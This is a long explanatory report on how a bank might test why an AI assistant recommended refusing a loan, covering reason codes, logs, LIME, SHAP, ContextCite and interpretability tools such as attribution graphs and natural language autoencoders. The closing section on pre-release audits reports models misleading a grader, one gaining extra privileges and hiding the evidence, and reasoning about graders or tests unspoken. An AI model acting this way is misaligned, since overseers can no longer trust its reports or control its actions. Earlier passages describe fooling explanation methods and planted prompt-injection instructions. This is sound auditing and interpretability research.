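Software can guarantee that the model picks a valid code by blocking every token that would not lead to one of these codes. It can also check the code against the applicant's file. R01 requires debt payments above the policy limit. This applicant's payments are 45% of income and the limit is 40%, so the record passes. The bank could run both checks on every refusal and truthfully report that every code was valid and matched the applicant's figures.

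All of this could be true even if the letter's halting English had decided the case. The list has no code for the letter, so the assistant could not have given that reason. An "other" code would make a faithful answer possible, but the assistant might still choose R01 because it fits the file. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) describes a similar failure in legal AI, where a model can cite a real and relevant authority that its verdict does not depend on.

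One advantage of codes over prose is that the bank can easily group them. It can take all the refusals marked R01, lower the debt payments to 30% of income and run the applications again. If the code is usually faithful, most should become approvals. Some will still be refused, because an applicant with high debts and a short employment history may fail on either ground alone, so the tester should also try changing both.

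The bank should then restore the debts and rewrite only the letters in fluent English. If many R01 refusals now become approvals, the code has left out something important. The code might be incomplete rather than false, since the bank may have refused some applicants only because they had both high debts and a poorly written letter. Even then, Regulation B does not let an American lender omit a principal reason.

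### Logs and version records

To reconstruct the recommendation, the bank needs the application and letter as the model received them, its instructions to the model, the exact model version and settings, the retrieved passages and the results of any calculations. It also needs the model's original output, any later changes to that output and a record of what the loan officer did. Software can check that every item is present and, if the bank signs its records digitally, that nobody has changed them since.

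Piernot writes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs but not the model version, prompt, retrieved documents or thresholds behind a particular result. Providers update the models they host, so a bank without version records may be unable to tell which model assessed an applicant.

A full log can help the bank find and correct faults that the model could not have reported. For example, it might show that the search software supplied last year's lending policy, or that another program changed 1,350 to 13,500 before the number reached the model.

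A log shows that the model received both the debts and the letter, but not which of them led it to recommend refusal. The bank can use the log to start investigating this by running the same version of the model with the same documents and changing only the letter. It has to repeat this test many times, and can do so only while the provider still offers that version.

*Agents*, products in which the model can call other software, produce more to log. The model writes a request, such as a web search or a query to a credit register, and other software carries it out and returns the result. Records of these calls are most useful for ruling out influences on an answer. If a complete log contains no search, no page from a search can have shaped the answer, but a page that does appear in the log may have had no influence. In *Sources of Truth* (2026), a study of questions about mental health, gpt-5.4-mini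 could search the web but did so in only 50.3% of requests. It still gave substantial answers to the rest, and those responses contained no record of a search.

People outside the organisation often cannot see even this much. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) cautions that the pages an AI search product cites are not a complete record of those it visited. The list of search results can be incomplete too. *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* (2026) examined ChatGPT responses from July 2026 that listed both search results and credited sources. Only 5 of the 604 credited addresses appeared among the 1,481 search results, so ChatGPT could not have chosen its sources from those results alone. An auditor who wants to know what the model received therefore needs the provider's internal log.

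## Scoring the parts of the input: LIME, SHAP and their limits

Unlike a log, *feature attribution* methods score each part of the input for its influence on the output. They calculate the scores from how the model's output changes when the input changes, so the scores do not depend on what the assistant writes about itself. Researchers developed the two best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, for models that turn an input into a single number, such as a credit score.

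### LIME: a simple model fitted around one case

A model that is too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply near one particular input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, built LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) on this idea. To explain a refusal, the software makes several thousand copies of the application, each with a random selection of words missing, and records the model's score for each copy. It then fits a linear model, which simply adds up a fixed weight for each word that is present. The weights are those that minimise

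Σ π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))²

Here *z* is an altered copy, *f*(*z*) is the original model's score for it, *g*(*z*) is the simple model's score, and π(*z*) is larger for copies that are closer to the original input. LIME also limits the number of words with weights, for example to ten, so that people can read the result. If "overdraft" gets a weight of −0.2, removing that word from this application should raise the approval score by about 0.2.

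Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models whose workings they already knew. They trained simple models to judge product reviews using at most ten words per review, and LIME found more than 90% of those words on average.

They also acknowledged two weaknesses. If the model is highly non-linear even near the input, no set of weights will describe it well. And some influences do not belong to any one part of the input. A model that labels sepia photographs "retro" relies on the colour of the whole picture, so hiding patches reveals little. The halting English of the covering letter is a similar case, because no single word makes the letter halting and deleting words only makes it worse. The bank would have to rewrite the letter to measure the effect of the English.

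### SHAP: sharing out the score

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrowed a formula from game theory, the Shapley value, which divides a payoff among players who earned it together. In their method, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), the players are the parts of the input. The payoff is the difference between the model's score for this input and its average score for a set of reference cases. The share of part *i* is

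φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of parts that leaves out *i*. Here *n* is the total number of parts, |*S*| is the number in the set, and *v*(*S*) is the model's score when only the parts in *S* are present. A part's share is the average change in the score from adding it, taken over every possible order of adding the parts one at a time.

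Suppose a model rates how positive the text "not bad" is, from 0 to 1. It gives 0.5 with neither word present, 0.3 for "not" alone, 0.1 for "bad" alone and 0.8 for both.

| Order of arrival | Change when "not" arrives | Change when "bad" arrives |
|---|---|---|
| "not", then "bad" | 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 |
| "bad", then "not" | 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 | 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.05 |

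The shares add up correctly, since 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.8. But they make "not" look fairly positive and "bad" slightly positive, when either word alone makes the text more negative. If the words' separate effects were added together, the pair would score −0.1. The combination adds the remaining 0.9, which the formula splits evenly between the two words, but the shares don't show this split.

A very different model can get the same shares. A second model could score 0.75 for "not" alone and 0.55 for "bad" alone, and match the first model's scores when both words are present and when neither is. Its shares would also be 0.25 for "not" and 0.05 for "bad". Deleting "not" would lower the first model's score to 0.1 but the second's only to 0.55, and nobody could tell from the shares which result to expect.

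A loan file can contain the same kind of combination, for example when high debts count against an applicant only if income is low. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that separate scores can fail even for very simple functions if the features are correlated, and proposes scoring groups of features instead. A single score of 0.3 for "not bad" would be more accurate than two separate scores. But someone still has to choose the groups, and a text contains a great many possible ones.

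### What changes with a language model

A credit model that uses 10 figures has 1,024 subsets to try. Each extra part doubles the number, so a text of 20 words has just over a million subsets and a letter of 200 words has about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, too many to calculate exact Shapley values by trying them all. Software can instead sample the subsets or treat whole sentences as the parts. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's kind of regression, with the right weights on the altered copies, produces Shapley values and needs fewer runs than averaging over orders.

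Leaving out part of the input is also harder with text than with a table, where software can replace an omitted figure with figures from other applicants. Deleting "not" from "I have not missed a payment" reverses the meaning, and most random deletions leave text that nobody would write, so the scores partly reflect how the model reacts to broken sentences. A language model may also guess what is missing, an objection Herrewijnen and colleagues raised to word deletion in general.

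LIME and SHAP both need a single number to explain. If the assistant answers only "approve" or "refuse", that number can be the probability of "refuse", but a three-paragraph assessment has no such number. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), on models that answer questions about images, describes how to calculate Shapley values separately for each token of an answer. For a 200-word letter and a 100-token answer, this would produce 20,000 scores, one for each pair of word and token. The paper's experiments use only one-token answers, such as yes or no.

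Language models can also give different answers to the same input, and Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) point out in *llmSHAP* that the mathematical guarantees of Shapley values assume the same input always gives the same output. They find that only some ways of applying the formula to language models keep these guarantees, with trade-offs between speed and exactness. Using the model's token probabilities instead of its sampled answers can reduce this randomness. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) scores the words of a prompt in this way, but it covers only seven prompts across eight models, which is little evidence of how well the method would work on loan files.

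### Removing sentences and passages

For an assistant that reads documents, removing whole sentences is more practical than removing words. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) does this to find which parts of a prompt led a model to write a particular statement. It repeatedly deletes a random selection of sentences from the documents and measures how likely the model is to produce the same statement from what remains. It then fits a linear model to the results, much as LIME does. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences, which has about 3 × 10²⁹ possible subsets of sentences.

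Scores like these could expose a post-rationalised citation, because a cited passage should score close to zero if the model answered from memory.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets of questions and news summaries. They deleted the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the probability of the statement fell. They also checked whether the scores predicted the effect of random deletions. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat every alternative tested. One alternative, reading the model's attention weights, worked nearly as well for Llama but quite poorly for Phi.

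When the researchers planted a malicious instruction in a document and the model obeyed it, ContextCite ranked that instruction as the most influential part more than 95% of the time. This is encouraging for security, but a planted instruction is easy to find because it is meant to take over the whole response. A covering letter may influence a loan recommendation much less.

Another alternative, deleting one sentence at a time, can miss the influence of information that appears twice. If the application form and the letter both give the debt payments as 1,350, deleting either sentence alone may change nothing, so both would seem irrelevant. ContextCite's random deletions remove both sentences in about a quarter of the runs, so the method can detect their joint effect.

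The bank would also have to choose which part of the output to explain. If it asks what led to the sentence "debt payments take up 45% of income", the debts and the income will probably get high scores, because the sentence repeats them. To learn why the assistant recommended refusal, the bank has to ask what led to the word "refuse". Even then, the calculation holds fixed everything the model wrote before that word, including the reasoning trace. If the letter influenced the refusal only through the trace, it may get a low score, because the trace stays the same when the software deletes the letter. The bank can avoid this by deleting or rewriting the letter many times and having the model write a new trace each time.

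### Different methods, different reasons

LIME alters the input at random, so two runs on the same application can produce different scores. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) rates its stability at 1 out of 5, against 4 for SHAP. These ratings are expert judgements based on earlier research, not measurements. A bank can make LIME more stable by using more altered copies of the application, but this would not show which method to believe when LIME and SHAP disagree.

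Explanation methods often disagree about the same prediction. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the data scientists interviewed said they had encountered conflicting explanations in their daily work. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Bordt, Finck and colleagues applied four methods to one person's predicted income, using the same model and data each time. One version of SHAP gave the first of the 12 features a large share of the credit, while a method based on counterfactuals ranked the ninth highest. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark of attribution methods on tabular data, found that no method was best in all conditions.

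Explanations can also change when the model changes, even if the decision stays the same. Bordt and colleagues trained a linear model and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to make predictions from a diabetes dataset. The two models agreed on 94% of cases, but SHAP could explain the same prediction quite differently for each model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports such differences between tree-based, linear and neural models in general. Both explanations may be correct, since two models can reach the same answer from different facts, but the reason an applicant receives then depends on which of several equally accurate models the bank chose.

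Bordt and colleagues also report a result that is more damaging to SHAP itself. They trained a classifier to detect breast cancer with 96% accuracy, then trained the same classifier on random labels, so it learned nothing about cancer. The SHAP explanations of the two classifiers were hard to tell apart.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. A bank would then have fewer conflicting explanations to account for, but two methods can agree and both be misleading. Agreement is useful evidence only if at least one of the methods also predicts what the model does.

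### Why the scores may not predict behaviour

A refused applicant might use the SHAP scores to work out whether lower debt payments would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that for many models, using the scores this way is no better than guessing.

Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output for the reference cases. It is *linear* if, whenever a model only adds up separate effects, each feature gets the score it would get on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another widely used method, have both properties.

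For example, suppose a model rates applicants only on their debt payments, and gives this applicant 0.4 and the average applicant 0.6. Completeness forces the score for debt payments to be 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. Because this score compares the applicant with other people, it would be −0.2 whether a slight fall in the payments would raise the model's rating, lower it or leave it unchanged.

Bilodeau and colleagues extended this to many features by treating the question as a test. *Sensitivity* is how often the test detects a behaviour that is there, and *specificity* is how often it correctly reports that the behaviour is absent. Each is taken at its worst over all the models the test might face. They proved that for any test based only on the scores,

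specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignores the model and tosses a coin achieves 0.5 on both, which is as good a combination as the theorem allows.

This worst-case result assumes that the model could take almost any shape away from the case in question, as neural networks can. It does not apply to simple linear models, which SHAP describes correctly. It also assumes features that take many values, like income, so it does not directly cover words, which are either present or absent. However, the two models that score "not bad" differently show that a similar failure can occur with words.

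To see whether the problem arises in practice, the researchers trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables (one on credit approvals) and three of images. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output moved. Then they checked whether the attribution scores could predict the direction of the change, or even predict whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and other methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case being explained sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did well on images.

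Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a precise question and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. In their example, about 20,000 runs would detect sensitivity to small changes in ten features more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms, provided the output cannot change too abruptly. A bank that suspects one factor, such as the letter's English, needs far fewer runs.

SHAP's supporters can reply that it at least follows stated rules. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of scores, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The scores must add up to the model's output, an absent part must score zero, and a part's score must not fall if the model changes so that the part contributes at least as much as before in every combination. *Shapley in Context* (2026) finds that a version of SHAP also follows rules drawn from finance when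 it explains language models' predictions about financial text, and argues that this helps banks manage the risks of their models.

These rules are an advantage over LIME, which can break the first and third. But they govern how to divide a total, while the applicant wants to know what would happen if something changed. The rule that scores must add up is also the completeness condition that causes the problem in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem. The proof that only one set of scores satisfies the rules applies only after someone has decided what counts as "absent" and which cases to compare with.

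### Faked and favourable explanations

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that a dishonest lender could hide discrimination from both methods. They built a system with a detector that recognised altered copies by how they differed from real loan applications. The system judged applicants purely on gender when the input looked real, and otherwise used a harmless rule based on the size of the loan instalments relative to income. LIME and SHAP probe a model mostly with altered copies, so their explanations mainly reflected the harmless rule.

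They repeated this with two other datasets, using classifiers that relied only on race. The table shows how often the attack kept the real factor from ranking first in the explanation.

| Dataset | Real factor | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| German loan applicants | Gender | 91% | 85% |
| Defendants in Florida | Race | 100% | 84% |
| Crime rates in US communities | Race | 100% | 100% |

The system built to fool LIME made exactly the same decisions on real cases as the openly biased classifier. The one built to fool SHAP matched it in only 75% to 91% of cases, depending on the dataset, so fooling SHAP meant changing some decisions. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence. This weakness could be at least as serious for language models, because text with random words missing is probably easy to recognise.

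A lender may not need to cheat. Bordt and colleagues argue that it can choose the attribution method, its settings, the model and the reference cases, and defend each choice as reasonable. In one of their examples with two groups of people, comparing a person with everyone instead of only their own group moved nearly all the attribution from one feature to another. Similarly, if the bank compares the refused applicant with people who all spend 45% of their income on debt, SHAP will give that figure no weight.

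When a developer wants to improve a model, this freedom does little harm, because everyone involved wants a useful explanation. But a bank and an applicant it has refused have opposing interests, and Bordt and colleagues conclude that these methods are unsuitable in such cases. They argue that an examiner who can run the model should ignore the bank's explanations and test the model's decisions directly.

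I find this persuasive, but I only partly agree with their further claim that a complicated model generally has no single true reason for a decision. That seems right about exactly how much each factor counted, where different methods give different answers. But there is a true answer to how often the assistant would have recommended approval if the letter had been fluent. A regulator could also fix the method, settings and reference cases in advance, so that the bank could no longer pick a convenient explanation. The bank would still choose the model, though, and the required scores might still fail to predict what the model does.

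### Whether a decision was wrong

Even an accurate attribution may not help an applicant overturn a loan refusal. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) examines what LIME and similar methods can prove about an individual decision. The paper defines a decision as *epistemically correct* if it is the one the lender should make given the applicant's true probability of repaying and the lender's own cut-off.

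A refusal can be right even when LIME's explanation of it conflicts with common sense. Suppose LIME reports that asking for a larger loan would improve the applicant's chances. The applicant might present this as evidence that the model is broken, but Freiesleben and colleagues prove that such a conflict shows at most that the model misjudges the probability of repayment for someone similar to the applicant. It shows even that only if LIME's simple model fits well and the common-sense rule holds.

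They prove similar results for counterfactuals and for Anchors, a method that looks for a few facts sufficient to fix the decision. Both methods can show that the model makes a wrong decision about somebody similar, but not that it made one about the person complaining. Since most models make mistakes somewhere, a bank could admit the error and still stand by its refusal. The theorems do not cover SHAP, but in a footnote they dismiss one version of it as even less suitable because it relies heavily on cases far from the applicant's.

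The paper identifies three kinds of evidence that would do better:

- **Wrong data.** If the assistant read debt payments of 1,350 as 13,500, the applicant can correct the figure and ask the bank to run the application again. A changed result is strong grounds for reversing the refusal.
- **Overlooked evidence.** The applicant might prove that a large debt ends next month, which the original file did not mention.
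- **Disagreement between equally good models.** If a bank trains ten models in the same way and three would approve the applicant, the estimated chance that a randomly chosen one gets the case wrong is at least 30%.

The last kind suits small credit models, which take little compute to retrain, but a bank cannot retrain a large language model ten times to resolve one complaint.

The paper's argument is narrower than its title suggests, because it judges decisions by the lender's own aims and deliberately leaves those aims unchallenged. If an applicant's halting English predicted missed payments, a refusal based on it could count as correct and still be unfair or unlawful. To challenge the refusal as unfair or unlawful, the applicant needs to show that their English influenced the decision, not that the lender misjudged the risk. A reliable explanation could help show this, but the experiments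 on SHAP give little reason to trust its explanations.

### Finding faults during development

Attribution methods have a better record as tools for developers. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that distinguished online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with religion. On ordinary websites about the two subjects, its accuracy was 57.3%. People with no training in machine learning then used LIME's explanations to choose words to remove, and after about 11 minutes per classifier, the classifiers were much more accurate on those websites.

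In another experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs in which only the wolves stood in snow. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 of them trusted the classifier and 12 suggested that it might be using the snow. Afterwards, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

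Both classifiers relied on obvious clues, so these results are weaker evidence about subtle influences. Still, a developer can use a method that is sometimes wrong. If LIME gives the snow a high score, the developer can test the classifier on a husky in snow, and a false lead wastes only a little time. The refused applicant usually has no access to the assistant and has to take the scores on trust.

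Loan officers fall in between, because they could ask for another run but may not see a reason to. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reviews earlier studies of people using AI with explanations and finds mixed results. Some explanations helped people rely on the AI less when it was wrong, while others made them rely on it more whether or not it was right. A chart with "debt payments" at the top could therefore lead an officer to approve the assistant's recommendation without opening the letter.

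## Explanations drawn from inside the model

LIME and SHAP work from a model's inputs and outputs. Anyone who has the model's weights can also record the calculations in between. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to use those calculations to explain the outputs. For the refused applicant, it might show whether the letter's halting English contributed to the word "refuse", even if the assistant mentioned only debts.

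### Finding, tracing and changing features

As a language model reads, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token. A single number rarely has one meaning, so researchers first break the activations into *features*, patterns that tend to appear with one recognisable concept, such as Texas or a number ending in 5. They often use a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns to rebuild each list of activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of patterns. They then label an entry by reading texts in which it is active. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes labelling as the slowest stage and the one where the process becomes less reliable.

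The second step is to trace how features combine into an output. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, built a replacement for part of Claude 3.5 Haiku out of 30 million features. They calculated how strongly each active feature affected the others and the next word, and drew the result as an *attribution graph*. The model answered "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to favour "Austin".

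The graph describes the replacement model, so the third step is to test the graph's account on the original model. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California instead, the original model answered "Sacramento".

An investigator could examine the loan recommendation the same way, by finding features that respond to halting English, tracing whether they contribute to the output "refuse", and then suppressing them to see whether the recommendation changes. Suppressing them is similar to rewriting the letter in fluent English, but it changes the model's internal response to the letter rather than the letter itself.

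### How the model adds 36 and 59

Such a trace can be detailed, as it was for the sum that Claude 3.5 Haiku explained by carrying the 1. On the path that estimated the size of the sum, features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 led to features for a total near 92. On the path for the last digit, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 led to features for a total ending in 5. Together, these results give 95, the number nearest 92 that ends in 5.

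Lindsey and colleagues also traced the computation in the conversation where they then asked the model how it had reached its answer. They found the same features, so the model had not switched to the schoolbook method for that conversation.

The 6-plus-9 feature was active even in text that has little to do with arithmetic lessons, such as when the model completed a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year of publication follows from the volume number and the year the journal began, and the model predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as it should if the feature performs the addition.

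This is strong evidence about one calculation, but it does not show how often a model's explanations are false. A sum is also unusually easy to study because it has two inputs and one correct answer, while a loan recommendation may depend on dozens of facts and on the tone of a letter.

### What the traces leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from these successes, and even in those cases the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Both proportions are the researchers' rough judgements, since nobody has a complete account of the model to compare with.

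Some of the loss occurs because the replacement does not reproduce the original exactly. The researchers add the difference to the graph as "error nodes", which they cannot interpret. The method also copies the model's attention patterns without explaining them, so a graph might show that information from the letter reached the recommendation without showing why the model drew on that part of the letter. More is lost when the researchers prune the graph and group related features by hand.

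A missing feature therefore proves little. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned rhyme in only about half the poems they examined. The model may not have planned rhymes in the others, or the dictionary may have lacked the right features. Likewise, a graph with no feature for halting English would not rule out the letter as a cause of the refusal.

The third step has limits too. Lindsey and colleagues often had to change features far beyond their normal levels to get an interesting effect, which suggests they had found only part of the mechanism. Anthropic also needed hours of work for each short prompt, and a loan file of many pages would need many times more.

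### Translating activations into text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that does not use the dictionary. It trains two copies of a language model as a pair. The first receives the activations at one token and writes a short description of them. The second receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activations. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding them accurately, which should push the first copy to include whatever the activations contain.

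The researchers score a natural language autoencoder (NLA) by the *fraction of variance explained*:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 10 and the NLA's rebuilt activations have an error of 3, the FVE is 0.7. The NLAs for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8. The score measures how well the second copy can recover the activations at one layer and one token at a time, which it can sometimes do from a partly false description. A score in this range therefore does not mean that the NLA explains 60% to 80% of the model's reasoning.

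The descriptions have some connection to behaviour. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a rhyme with "rabbit", the NLA's description of its activations already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description to mention a mouse, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model. The model then stopped using "rabbit" and usually chose "mouse" or "house", though only about half the attempts succeeded cleanly.

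However, NLAs also make false statements about the text the model is reading, at a rate the researchers call substantial. Given a passage on Korean history, one named a historical source that the passage did not mention. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. Anyone with the text can check claims about the text, but there is no comparable way to check a claim that the model suspected something or intended to deceive.

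Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the false claims on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. For a short period at the end of training, an AI judge rewarded true statements about the text and penalised false ones, and the accuracy of the checkable claims rose substantially. When they applied the same rewards throughout training, the descriptions became vague and heavily hedged, which is one way to avoid the penalty for false statements.

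Compute also limits the method. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each token it describes, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. A bank could examine a few points in a loan file, but it would need some idea of which ones to choose.

One of Bazzani and Mossing's experiments resembles the case of the applicant's letter. They gave Qwen3-8B English essays by people with nine different native languages and asked it to identify each writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, it did better when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the essay. So the model had picked up information about the writers that it could not reliably report. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen3-8B from the essays alone, so this gap may shrink in more capable models.

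### Whether the descriptions identify causes

Suppose an NLA's description of the assistant's activations includes "non-native English speaker". The bank would know that the model had represented this information, but the applicant needs to know whether it affected the recommendation.

*Would this change your answer?* tested whether tools that read activations help with questions of this kind. The researchers collected examples of language models behaving oddly in ordinary conversations, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a computer function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30.

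They then showed the original conversation and a proposed edit to a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. They scored its answers by AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen edit that changes the behaviour above one that doesn't. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. Across 1,294 such claims about Gemma, Opus 4.8 scored 0.814 from the conversation alone. With one of three tools for reading Gemma's activations, it scored between 0.808 and 0.812.

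The result held with other predictors and with more generous use of the tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse with the NLA, falling from 0.793 to 0.654. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited detail and the behaviour but almost never connected them. Of the 479 behaviour-changing edits that the researchers checked, only 3 had descriptions explicitly stating that one caused the other.

Some descriptions were misleading. When a user asked about the goals of people who stream on Twitch, Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". The user had not mentioned that channel, and Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions referred to famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default setting would make no difference.

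These tools have done better in *auditing games*, where researchers train a model to have a hidden flaw and ask an investigator to find it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that exploited known errors in the system that scored its answers. AI investigators using an NLA could discover this without access to the training data. *Would this change your answer?* offers a plausible reason for the difference. A planted flaw often appears in the activations as a concept absent from the conversation, whereas the cause of ordinary behaviour is usually something in the prompt, such as the applicant's letter, alongside everything else the assistant read.

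Bazzani and Mossing found a similar limit when they tested whether NLA descriptions could reveal that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Scores stopped improving early in training, and none of their changes to the method clearly helped. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt, in which case better descriptions would not solve the problem.

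For the bank, rewriting the letter and rerunning the application is still a more direct test than using tools that read activations. Those tools are more useful for suggesting what to test, or for questions that no simple edit can answer, such as whether a model represented its input as a possible test.

### Information that does not change the output

A model can also contain the right information and still give the wrong answer. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, studied this with 400 medical messages, of which 144 described a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, flagged only 65 of the hazards (45.1%). Yet a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, separated hazardous messages from harmless ones with an AUROC of 98.2%.

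The paper subtracts 45.1% from 98.2% to report a "53-point gap" between what the model represents and what it does. But 45.1% is the share of hazards that the model flagged, while 98.2% is the probe's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random hazardous message above a random harmless one. A fairer comparison would allow the probe the same false alarm rate as the model, which wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless messages. The AUROC implies that the probe would then catch at least 88% of the hazards, leaving a gap of at least 43 points.

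The probe's score may also partly reflect writing style rather than how the model represents hazards. A doctor wrote 200 of the messages for the study, including 132 of the hazards. The other 200 came from real patients and included only 12. A probe that only recognised which messages the doctor had written would already reach an AUROC of about 83%.

Basu and colleagues next tried to correct the errors by changing the activations. They applied three of the methods to Qwen and the other to Steerling-8B, a model designed around labelled medical concepts.

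| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Changing labelled concepts in Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Raising sparse-autoencoder features linked to hazards | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Shifting activations at the layer where right and wrong answers differed most | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Pushing activations strongly towards those of correct detections | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

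The last method helped but left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected. Changing the labelled concepts worked no better than changing random ones. The zeros for the sparse autoencoder are harder to interpret, because the intervention may have been too weak to test the idea. The researchers trained the autoencoder only on their own 400 messages, and changing random features had no effect either.

A larger comparison, *AxBench* (2025) by Wu and colleagues, measured how well different methods *steer* a model, that is, push its output towards a chosen concept. Simple prompting and further training both beat sparse autoencoders. Jørgensen and Hansen partly dispute this result in *Steering LLMs?* (2026). When they used labelled examples to choose and name the features, sparse autoencoders came close to the benchmark's reference for further training. Poor choice or labelling of features may explain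 much of the earlier failure. Poor labels are also a problem for explanations, because they make a trace less informative.

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging the field by whether its findings support concrete decisions and interventions. This is a reasonable standard for developers who want to repair a model, but an explanation can be useful without meeting it. The applicant would benefit from knowing that the letter decided the case even if nobody could remove its influence. The hazard study raises a separate problem for the applicant, because information can be present in a model's activations without determining its answer. Finding it there therefore does not establish a cause.

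### Inspection before release

Anthropic has used these methods in pre-release testing since at least 2025. According to *Would this change your answer?*, the system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) and Claude Mythos 5 (2026) describe using them to investigate questions such as whether a model recognised a test without mentioning it, reasoned about its grader or had unexpressed negative emotions. Nobody knows the true answers to such questions, so the cards hedge most of their examples.

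Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe three cases from the 2026 audits in enough detail to see how Anthropic used the evidence.

| Model | What it did | What the NLA suggested | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Answered English prompts in Russian and other languages | It treated the user as a native speaker of that language | Faulty training data paired translated prompts with untranslated replies |
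| Claude Opus 4.6 | Reported 491 when a deliberately faulty tool returned 492 | It had worked out 491 before using the tool | An attribution graph showed the same |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Broke a rule against macros, then added a line of code denying it | The line was a trick to mislead a grader | In a simpler test, a promised reward changed Opus 4.6's answers |

In the first case, the descriptions led to an identifiable fault in the training data. The third case depends more heavily on the NLA, because a test on another model cannot confirm why Mythos Preview wrote that line. Bazzani and Mossing also mention that an early version of Mythos Preview found a way to gain extra computer privileges and then removed the evidence, which the NLA described as an attempt to avoid detection. In Claude Opus 4.8, NLAs picked up apparent reasoning about a grader when neither the prompt nor the output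 mentioned one.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised when it was being tested. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response if any description referred to an evaluation. The share of responses counted exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 sets of tests, and on seven of those the model never mentioned being tested. The share was 4% in ordinary coding sessions. It generally fell when the researchers made the tests more realistic, which supports the method. However, sampling more tokens would raise the share, so it does not measure how often the model recognised a test.

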